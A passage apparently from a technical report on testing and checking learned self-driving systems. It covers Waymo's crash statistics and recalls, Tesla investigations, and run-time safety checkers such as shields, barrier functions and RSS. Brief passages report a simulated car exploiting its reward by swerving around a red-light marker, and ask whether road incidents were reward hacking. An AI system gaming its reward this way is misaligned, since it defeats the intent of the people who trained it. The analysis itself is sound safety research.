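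A failed search proves much less. If testers draw 1,000 situations at random from real traffic and none ends in a crash, the rule of dividing three by the number of tests still applies, so the crash rate is probably below 0.3% per test. A trained adversary does not choose situations at random, so 1,000 unsuccessful attempts set no such limit. The car may be safe, or the adversary may be bad at finding crashes. On Feng and colleagues' motorway, a tester using only ordinary reinforcement learning would have seen the search stall and might have concluded that the car was hard to crash.

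Kuutti and colleagues' reinforcement-trained policy had no crashes in 25,000 episodes with the lead car limited to 30 metres per second. When the researchers raised the limit to 35, the same method caused 16 crashes in another 25,000 episodes. In one of the two faster settings, the first crash came after an average of 2,451 episodes in a 2,500-episode run, so a slightly shorter search could easily have missed the problem.

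Corso argues that confidence in a car should grow the longer a search runs without finding a failure. This is reasonable if testers have separate evidence that the search is good at finding faults. They could get some by planting known faults in a driver and counting how many the search finds. A search that finds 19 out of 20 deserves more trust than one that finds 5, although testers can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of.

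## What driverless fleets have shown on public roads

Simulated tests can expose a fault, but they cannot show how often a fleet hurts people on real streets. The best evidence of that comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Yet its cars have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes.

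### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's driverless cars were in about 180 crashes in which someone reported an injury. At the average rate for human drivers, they would have been in about 1,020. The table shows injury crashes per million miles.

| Area | Miles driven (millions) | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
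| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All areas | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The percentage reduction in crashes depends on the human crash rate as much as on the cars' own. Waymo's crash rate is slightly higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but the reduction is larger in San Francisco because the human crash rate there is more than three times the rate in Phoenix.

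The improvement also varied by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404, and 7 with pedestrians instead of 93. The improvement was much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 instead of 169, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The figures include crashes regardless of fault, so they don't show how often another driver hit a Waymo from behind.

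### How Waymo builds the comparison

A federal order requires companies to report even minor contacts involving driverless cars, while most statistics on human drivers include only crashes reported to police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56 per million miles, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes in which an airbag inflates, and the reduction there is also 82%, so the correction does not explain the result.

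Waymo also adjusts the human benchmark for where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 80% of its driving in the centre should be compared with a benchmark of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2. If the fleet had 2.6 crashes per million miles, its rate would be about 7% below the unadjusted human average but half the adjusted benchmark.

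The method does not account for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it does not show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person in a new car. The reinsurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, led a study of insurance claims that partly addresses the age of the cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

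The crash record also reflects the whole service, including its maps, hand-written rules and human helpers, so it cannot isolate the effect of the learned policy. For example, a Waymo vehicle can request information from a remote worker when it encounters something unusual.

### Outside checks and criticisms

*Traffic Injury Prevention* has published peer-reviewed versions of the comparison, the latest covering 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the latest version's main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. Waymo ran these studies itself, but it publishes the underlying data, so other researchers can repeat the calculation.

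The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. Waymo's later figure for Austin covers a different period and only crashes with injuries, so the two results do not conflict. The size of the advantage depends on which crashes researchers count.

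Analysts cited by Quartz object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Their record is therefore weak evidence about unmapped or rural roads. Waymo's comparison also covers only surface streets, because the company has too few freeway miles for a separate freeway comparison, so the 82% figure doesn't apply to the freeways from which California has now barred its cars.

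Crash statistics also omit incidents that don't involve a crash, even though some of these, such as delaying an ambulance, can lead to a death. *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* (Baron) reports that emergency officials in San Francisco complained that robotaxis repeatedly blocked their vehicles.

Some criticism uses raw crash totals, which can mislead. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, but the newspaper's own analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling.

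### What the mileage shows about deaths

Waymo's total is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that calculation requires those miles to be driven without a death. Waymo does not report deaths separately, and its total combines miles driven on many software releases. The company acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to detect a difference in deaths.

The figures for crashes that seriously injured or killed someone are more informative. Waymo counts about 3, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Chance has a large effect on a count this small, and the standard 95% interval for the expected number runs from 0.6 to 8.8. Even 8.8 would be about 85% below the human figure. The true count could be somewhat higher, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it obtains the police report.

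A fleet with so few serious crashes is unlikely to kill people more often than human drivers do. But a rare fault that has not shown up in 271 million miles could still kill several people, especially at freeway speeds. Waymo also used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but the test included only situations where human drivers had failed, so it cannot reveal failures that only the software would have.

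### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, some of Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping or slowing down for these buses.

Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) why its cars sometimes drove on while waiting for a school bus. It had designed them to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. This feature caused no such problem until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, so the car moved.

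An update to one part of the software had therefore changed the effect of another part that had worked before. Testers who checked only whether the new predictions were more accurate could easily have missed this.

The cars received 12 citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. Waymo installed a correction on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall in December. A recall of a driverless fleet can be a software update, and the cars may never leave the road. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

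Austin's school district reported five more violations in November, after Waymo had announced updates, though the company was still installing the correction for part of that month. Later cases are clearer evidence that the updates did not end the violations. In a video from 19 December, described in The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*, a Waymo slows down but does not fully stop while an adult and a child cross in front of it. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January.

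In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the correction had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

The correction did not end the violations, but it may have reduced them. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the correction, and much more time has passed since. For example, if there had been 20 violations in the 8 weeks before the correction and 30 in the 50 weeks after it, most would have come afterwards even though the weekly rate had fallen by 76%. A fair test would compare violations per encounter with a school bus. The lack of recent citations is also weak evidence, since a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

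### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and entered construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving and improved how its cars receive information about planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. A passenger, Elliot Slade, said in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* that his car sped up despite construction signs and flashing lights.

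In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo wrote that its cars had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" had not recognised the construction zone. Waymo updated the software to recognise these zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car may be in one, and also made it easier for remote workers to help. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June.

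The entries started again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, based on the company's filing. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. A video described in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

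California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called them an imminent hazard to public safety and noted that the new entries came after corrective measures. Waymo, which described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents", suspended driverless freeway rides in every market. On 19 November, it filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles. At the end of the month, it was still keeping its driverless cars off freeways while it worked on a permanent fix.

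The June update therefore did not stop cars from entering closed lanes, but the cause may have varied. Failing to detect cones is a different fault from detecting them but ranking something else as more dangerous, and Waymo's "and/or" leaves both possible.

None of the 11 autumn entries led to a collision or injury, but 11 is too few to show that such entries are safe. Even if each entry had an independent 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no collisions in 11 entries (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05).

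### An officer hidden by traffic

Waymo filed another recall the same day, after a crash on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, passing traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

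A human driver would normally assume that the instruction still applied. The car may have kept no record of the instruction, or it may have recorded it and wrongly treated it as expired. Waymo finished installing an update on 6 November. It is too early to tell whether the update worked, because the situation is uncommon and a few weeks without an incident are weak evidence.

### Tesla

NHTSA is also investigating Tesla's FSD (Supervised), a system for privately owned cars that requires an attentive human driver. In October 2025, the agency opened an inquiry into 2.9 million vehicles after dozens of reports that cars using the system had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. Some of these cars had crashed and injured people. By early December, the agency was examining 62 complaints, according to Ott in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*.

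Tesla's general defence is that it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to take over. That bears on who is responsible but doesn't explain why a car would run a red light. Many of the drivers involved in accidents said they had no warning before the car behaved erratically.

An older NHTSA inquiry concerns driving in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. It began with four crashes and grew to nine. The agency has raised it to an engineering analysis, a step it takes when it finds signs that a safety problem may be real and significant. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* notes that nearly all of the 55 documents on the agency's case page are fully redacted or contain Tesla's requests for redaction. The public therefore cannot learn from them what failed, what Tesla changed or whether the fault came back.

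Neither inquiry gives a failure rate that can be compared with Waymo's. A human supervisor prevents some crashes, so the reports miss many of the software's mistakes. The reports may also include crashes that a more attentive supervisor would have prevented.

Tesla now runs driverless taxis too. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that these cars exceed the speed limit in active school zones (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, NHTSA, 2026). The petitioner supplied three video links, and the agency had received no reports of crashes or injuries from the alleged fault. So far, NHTSA is only deciding whether to grant the petition.

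### What public reports leave out

Nobody outside the companies can tell whether reinforcement learning played any part in these incidents, though they resemble the simulation experiments. A simulated car in Tartu learned to swerve around a red-light marker because it lost no reward for doing so, and Tesla's cars reportedly run red lights. Waymo's cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, as a car with a badly weighted reward function might.

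Several different faults could produce the same video of a car entering a closed lane. The cameras may have missed the cones, the map may have been out of date, or the planner may have learned from human drivers who crossed cones. A hand-written rule may have ranked the hazards badly, the separate layer that checks planned paths may have failed to reject a bad one, or the reward function may have been faulty.

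Official reports sometimes narrow down the possible causes of a fault. In the school bus case, Waymo identified a change in how its cars predict other road users' intentions. In May 2026, it recalled cars that could slow down without stopping after detecting a flooded lane on a faster road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Since the cars had detected the water, the fault was probably in how they responded to it. But neither description shows whether a trained network or a programmer's rule made the decision, or how any network involved had been trained. In both the school bus report and the June report on construction zones, the "Description of the cause" field is blank.

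Individual crash reports have less detail. One federal report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, records the weather, the road type, the car's movement and the version of the driving system. This information helps people count crashes, but it doesn't show whether the system failed to see something or saw it and made a bad decision.

To show that an incident was reward hacking, investigators would need the reward function and evidence that the unwanted behaviour had earned more reward in training than the intended behaviour. The Tartu researchers had both because they had built the simulator. The public accounts of these road incidents include neither, so they don't prove or rule out reward hacking.

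### How a low crash rate and repeated errors fit together

Much of Waymo's advantage probably comes from avoiding ordinary human failings such as drunk driving, texting and falling asleep. Suppose human drivers would have 1,000 injury crashes over some distance. A driverless fleet avoids 900 of them but has 80 that hardly any human driver would have had. It has 180 crashes in total, 82% fewer, but almost half of them look baffling to people. The baffling crashes also attract the most attention, and the 900 avoided crashes go unreported.

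Many of the errors in this section would not raise the crash rate, because they caused no collision. When a Waymo car illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone, it adds miles to the company's total but no crash. The crash rate can therefore keep falling while a dangerous behaviour becomes more common.

Errors also repeat because the cars share software. In December 2023, a Waymo in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. CNN's *Waymo recalls software after two self-driving cars hit the same truck* (2024) reports Waymo's explanation that both cars wrongly predicted how the tow truck and pickup would move. Two human drivers could also have made this mistake, but the first driver's error would not have made the second's nearly as likely.

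Suppose each human driver has a 1 in 1,000 chance of entering a closed lane by mistake. If their errors are independent, the chance that three in a row do so is 1 in a billion. Now suppose a fleet's software misreads 1 closure in 1,000, and every car misreads the same one. The average error rate is still 1 in 1,000, but at that closure every car drives in until someone stops them.

Waymo's April and May entries fit this pattern, involving 13 cars but only three dates. They are closer to three observations than to 13 for estimating how often the software encounters a closure it cannot handle. Waymo also assumes that crashes are independent when it calculates confidence intervals for its crash rates, so the intervals would be too narrow if one fault caused many crashes.

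Shared software also lets corrections spread quickly. Waymo installed its school bus update on more than 3,000 cars in 12 days, faster than anyone could retrain that many human drivers. But the release that created the school bus problem had reached the fleet the same way two months earlier.

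## Independent checks on a learned driver while it drives

A software update created the school bus fault in Waymo's cars, and nobody can prove that the next update won't create another. Engineers can avoid part of this problem by verifying a run-time checker instead of the policy. The checker is a much smaller program that accepts each action the policy proposes or substitutes a safe one. A proof about the checker stays valid when engineers retrain the policy.

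At the zebra crossing, a checker could compare the commanded deceleration with v²/2d, the deceleration needed to stop from speed v within distance d, and apply v²/2d whenever the policy commands less. This rule is easy to verify, but at 15 metres per second and 10 metres from the crossing, stopping requires 11.25 metres per second squared, more than most cars can manage. A useful checker has to intervene while a safe action still exists, and most of the difficulty is in working out when that is.

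*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces the design to the Simplex architecture, in which a high-performance controller runs the machine until it comes close to breaking a safety condition, and then a simpler, verified controller takes over.

### Shields built from temporal logic

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues describe a checker called a shield. They compute it from a set of rules in temporal logic and an abstraction, which is a coarse model of what the world may do after each action. An algorithm treats the two as a game in which the world can make any move the abstraction allows, and finds every state from which the system can keep the rules forever. The shield blocks any action that could lead out of those states.

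One example is a tank that must stay below 100 litres and never run dry. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, the outflow may be zero, and the valve has to stay open for at least three seconds. The shield blocks any attempt to open the valve above 93 litres, because up to 6 litres could flow in before the valve may close, and a tank at 94 litres could then reach 100.

Another test used a toy car that learned to drive around a block. It moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by 7.5 degrees, so it needed about 23 pixels to turn away from a wall straight ahead. The shield took two seconds to compute, and its only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed, even during training, and it learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing when training ended.

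A shield can restrict the policy's choices before it acts or correct its action afterwards. Correction works on a finished policy, even a black box (*Follow the STARs*, 2025). But a policy that trains behind a correcting shield may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield on after training. If the shield then failed on the road, the car would be driven by a worse policy than one trained without a shield.

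The guarantee holds only if the world behaves as the abstraction allows. In the game, the shield wins whenever something happens that the abstraction rules out. If engineers assume that nobody steps out from behind a parked van, a shield that is correct under that assumption may let the car pass the van at full speed.

### Control barrier functions

Speeds and distances vary continuously, which suits a different kind of checker. A control barrier function h assigns a number to each state, positive where there is room to spare and zero at the edge of safety. The checker requires

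dh/dt ≥ −αh,

so the margin h may shrink, but only slowly when little of it is left.

*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) applies this to a full-size truck following another vehicle. Here h is the gap minus a required gap that depends on both speeds. With both vehicles at 16 metres per second, the required gap is 21.5 metres. The truck starts 27.4 metres behind, so its margin is 5.9 metres. With α set to 0.1 per second, the margin may shrink by at most 0.59 metres per second at the start, and by at most 0.1 metres per second once it is down to 1 metre. The checker changes the ordinary controller's command only when that command would break the limit.

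In simulation, the truck kept its distance when the vehicle ahead braked hard. The real truck consistently broke this requirement, because its acceleration lagged behind the command and differed from it by up to about 4 metres per second squared. The theorem was correct but relied on an inaccurate model of the truck. The researchers redesigned the checker to tolerate an error of 4.5 metres per second squared, and the truck then braked early enough. They had designed the controller by hand, but a learned one would have had the same problem, since the error arose between the checker and the wheels.

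*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) uses a barrier function to constrain a reinforcement learner's actions, and estimates the unknown part of the machine's response from data. Because of that estimate, the safety guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, such as 95%. When no available action meets the barrier function's limit, the method picks the action that violates it least. The guarantee is then only that the machine stays within a larger set of states, some of them outside the original safe set.

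### Transferring a machine-checked proof to a learner

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer wanted a guarantee without probabilities. They explain why in a later review, *Safe AI for CPS*. A disturbance with a 5% chance may still occur at some point in a long drive, so a safety argument cannot ignore it.

Their method starts with a model of a car following another. The model lists the actions the controller may take and the conditions for each, and describes the motion with differential equations. They use the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that no sequence of permitted actions leads to a crash. A second tool turns the model into two tests that run in the car, with a proof that the tests match the model. One test, the controller monitor, checks whether the model permits an action, and the other, the model monitor, checks whether the last movement agreed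 with the equations.

Suppose the gap is 50 metres and closing at 10 metres per second, and braking can reduce the closing speed by 2 metres per second every second. Braking until the gap stops closing would use 10²/(2 × 2) = 25 metres, so the car is safe. If the learner's next action is to speed up by 2 metres per second over one second, the gap would be 39 metres and closing at 12 metres per second. Braking would then use 36 metres, so the controller monitor allows the action. If the learner chose the same action again, the gap would be 26 metres and closing at 14 metres per second. Braking would then need 49 metres, so the monitor blocks the action.

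Their theorem states that a learner restricted to permitted actions never reaches an unsafe state, even while it is learning by trial and error. The theorem makes no assumption about the learning algorithm, but it makes the strong assumption that the equations allow whatever actually happens after any permitted action in any state. The equations need not predict exactly what will happen. They can allow, for example, any disturbance between two limits. The theorem also assumes that the learner observes the complete state, and the algorithm as written assumes that at least one permitted action always exists.

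The table shows what happened from 12,848 starting positions after 100,000 steps of training in a simulator that matched the model.

| Outcome | Ordinary learner | Learner with monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 10,492 | 0 |
| Lost the car ahead | 2,284 | 12,375 |
| Followed it properly | 72 | 473 |

The monitors prevented every crash, as the theorem requires, but the car braked so much that it fell too far behind the car ahead in 96% of cases. Fulton and Platzer write that the monitored learner fell behind less often, which contradicts their table. The learner without monitors drove so badly that the comparison doesn't show how much the monitors would hinder a competent driver.

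When the model monitor detects that the world no longer matches the equations, the algorithm lets the learner take any action, because the proof can no longer be used to tell safe actions from unsafe ones. In a test that shifted the car by two units in 5% of steps, the monitored learner crashed from 5 starting positions and the ordinary one from 10,561. This small departure from the equations did little harm in the test, but the theorem no longer guaranteed safety. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) continues this line of work.

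### The distance to the car in front

A model of traffic has to include other drivers. If it allows them to do anything, no car can safely leave its parking space. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, propose limits on what a careful driver must expect. They wrote it at Mobileye, and call the model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. For a car following another, the minimum distance is

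d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B).

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, and a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. During the response time, the rear car covers 10 + 0.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second. It then needs 21²/8 = 55.125 metres to stop, while the front car needs 20²/16 = 25 metres. The minimum distance is therefore 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres, a gap of about two seconds.

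The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as changing one at a time shows.

| Assumption | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 40.4 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 56.5 m |
| Own braking of only 3 m/s², as on a wet road | 58.8 m |
| Car ahead can stop instantly | 65.4 m |

When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a during the response time and must then brake at a rate of at least b. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, as long as the front car brakes no harder than B and doesn't reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies these car-following rules.

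A checker for this rule needs two speeds, a distance and some arithmetic, but somebody has to choose values such as B. A large B covers more real braking but makes the car leave gaps that other drivers will fill. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because the values determine what a driver may reasonably assume about everyone else.

### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's cars carry a run-time checker, which Waymo calls an onboard validation layer. It tests each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo describes the layer as independent and "non-negotiable" for expanding driverless service safely, but also calls it "AI-based" and says it uses techniques like reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

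The two descriptions are compatible if, for example, ordinary code applies the physical limits and a trained network judges what the law requires in a particular scene, but Waymo doesn't explain how it divides the work. Engineers have less to verify if the layer is ordinary code, because they can prove a stopping-distance test correct once and keep using it. If the layer is a trained network, they have to verify that network instead of the learned driver. Its job is easier than driving, because it only has to accept or reject one path and can lean towards caution, but engineers still can't tell from its weights how it will behave.

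The layer's independence is also uncertain. Waymo writes that its Foundation Model's lists of objects and road features help the car validate paths while driving, and that the model also outputs "signals for trajectory validation". At least some of the layer's information therefore seems to come from the same model as the paths it checks. If that model misses a row of cones, the layer may lack the information needed to reject a path between them.

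If the layer tests every path, either it accepted the ones that took Waymo's cars into closed freeway lanes or something overrode it. None of the autumn entries into closed lanes led to a collision, so the layer may have been good at preventing crashes but poor at recognising closures.

### The case for one network without a separate check

Companies that favour end-to-end driving distrust hand-written safety logic. Wayve's complaint that such logic is brittle also applies to checkers. A rule that suits ordinary traffic may block the right response to an unusual situation, which is when the policy's wider experience is most useful.

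Waymo accepts much of this. It has moved from many specialised modules to a few large models so that data, rather than "brittle human priors", determine what matters. But it objects to pure end-to-end driving because people can't easily tell how such a system reaches a decision. The disagreement is about whether a separate component should make the final decision.

Whether a checker makes the car safer depends on how often the checker is wrong. Suppose that in a million kilometres a policy proposes 10 paths that would each cause a crash, and the checker catches 9 of them. Over the same distance it also vetoes 100 good paths, and one in 50 of those vetoes causes a crash. The car then has 3 crashes instead of 10, 1 from the path the checker missed and 2 from needless vetoes. If the policy becomes ten times safer and the checker stays the same, the car would have 0.1 + 2 = 2.1 crashes with the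 checker and 1 without it. The case for removing the checker therefore gets stronger as policies improve, unless the checker improves too. Waymo's posts give no figures for either kind of error.

### Shared perception

A checker that receives its list of objects from the policy's own perception cannot detect an object missing from that list. Suppose the policy's perception misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and a separate system misses one in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both systems miss the same pedestrian in one case in 10 million, but if both miss people in the same fog, the figure could be close to one in 10,000, the rate for the policy's perception alone.

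Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on redundancy. They aim for one fatal error in a billion hours and argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving can validate the sensing. Two independent systems that each fail about once in 30,000 hours would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Testers can measure a failure rate of one in 30,000 hours, but the one-in-a-billion figure holds only if the failures are independent.

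*AutoAgent0* (2026) gives the checker its own object detection. The checker compares camera images with lidar readings and uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to look for missed or falsely detected objects. A rule-based program then scores each path that the driving policy proposes. On Fail2Drive, a set of simulated routes with unusual hazards, this nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals for three policies. The system used extra pedestrian and stationary-obstacle detectors trained for these tests, so better detection probably explains part of the gain.

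### No safe action, or only an illegal one

When a car on a motorway has other cars ahead, behind and on both sides, nothing it does can guarantee that none of them will hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that a car could avoid this situation altogether only by staying in the car park. They promise only that a car following their model will not cause an accident. That may not reassure passengers, who could still be hurt in an accident that another driver causes.

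Other methods deal with the problem less satisfactorily. Fulton and Platzer excluded starting positions from their test if even full braking would end in a crash. In *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), a checker around cruise-control policies resorts to emergency braking, but the paper states that its results do not show that this keeps the car safe.

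Braking can cause a crash. If a checker wrongly stops a car from 20 metres per second at 8 metres per second squared, the car halts in 25 metres. A driver behind at the same speed, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, needs about 63 metres, so anyone following closer than about 38 metres will hit it. Under RSS, the following driver would be responsible, and a checker built only on the RSS rule for following distance would not flag the stop.

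A checker that stops a car safely may also keep it from finishing its trip. Alshiekh and colleagues give "always driving in the correct lane" as an example of a rule that temporal logic can express. If a broken-down lorry blocks that lane and the only way past is across the centre line, a shield with this rule will make the car wait until somebody moves the lorry, and the car will meet its specification the whole time. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, most such checkers cover local safety, such as avoiding a collision, and don't test whether the car can still complete its trip.

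Engineers can add an exception, but they have to define it exactly. Passing the lorry might mean driving 40 metres at 5 metres per second, which takes 8 seconds. An oncoming car at 15 metres per second covers 120 metres in that time. Together the two distances make 160 metres, so the rule could allow the self-driving car to cross the line if it can see at least that much empty road. On a bend it can't see that far, and a human driver would probably edge out and look. Engineers would need another exception for that, and another for a police officer who waves the car through. Each exception adds to the checker more of the kind of rules that end-to-end driving was meant to replace.

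*AutoAgent0* handles blocked roads more flexibly. Lane keeping is only one part of the checker's score, alongside collisions, staying on the drivable surface and progress. When the checker rejects all of the policy's paths, a vision-language model chooses a manoeuvre such as creeping forward, reversing or going around, and the checker scores the result. The car can therefore leave its lane for a good reason, but the scoring has not been proven safe. If no manoeuvre is acceptable, the car stops, which is how it avoided some collisions on Fail2Drive.

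### What the checks cost

Simple checkers need little computing time. In *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, the cruise-control checker and the policy together took about 2 milliseconds per decision on an ordinary processor. The larger drawback is the effect on how the car drives. *AutoAgent0* made the ride less comfortable on a second benchmark, though the cars completed more of the tasks.

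*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) measures the trade-off between safety and progress more directly. Its method adjusts a learned planner's paths before the car follows them, and one term in the calculation rewards moving forward. Over 220 simulated routes, collisions fell from 117 to 97. The cars also got further along their routes, so collisions per kilometre fell more steeply, from 8.19 to 5.62. Both rates are far worse than those on real roads, so the result is weak evidence of how a checker would affect a good driver. When the researchers removed the progress term in a smaller experiment, the cars had fewer collisions per kilometre but moved forward much less. When they removed a test for whether the vehicles' outlines would overlap, the cars drove almost exactly as far but had 17 collisions instead of 10.

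Safety and progress don't always conflict. *DriveSafer* (2026) uses a map to reject paths that leave the road and to generate alternatives. It improved both road-keeping and progress on a standard benchmark, though part of the improvement came from training the planner with safety penalties rather than from the checks.

In *WiseMove*, Lee, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2019) trained a car to cross a simulated junction, then added a search that tests possible futures against traffic rules written in temporal logic. Successful crossings rose from 89.7% to 98.0%, and collisions fell from 4.41% to 1.40%. These figures somewhat overstate the search's benefit, because every run with the search used a policy that already succeeded 92% of the time. The search also samples only some of the possible futures, so it reduces collisions without guaranteeing that none will occur.

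Another way to reduce how much a checker hurts performance is to vary how strict it is. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) relaxes the checker when the policy is confident and tightens it when the policy is not. In preliminary races with small model cars, this was as fast as the most permissive fixed checker in the conditions the checker was designed for, and as safe as the strictest one outside them. The method works only if the policy's confidence falls when it is about to fail. KataGo's confidence usually stayed high until just before it lost its ring of stones, so a checker that relied on that confidence would have stayed at its most permissive until then.

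## How standards and regulators approve learned driving

A company that has tested its car, proved what it can about the car's behaviour and added a run-time checker must still persuade somebody that the whole car is fit to carry passengers. Engineering standards describe how to build that argument, and laws determine who has to accept it. The two overlap. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles in the EU, requires assessors to be competent in two of the standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

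### Four standards

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems, whether from a broken sensor or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could do so, and how easily a driver could keep control. The rating determines how strictly they have to design and test the parts involved.

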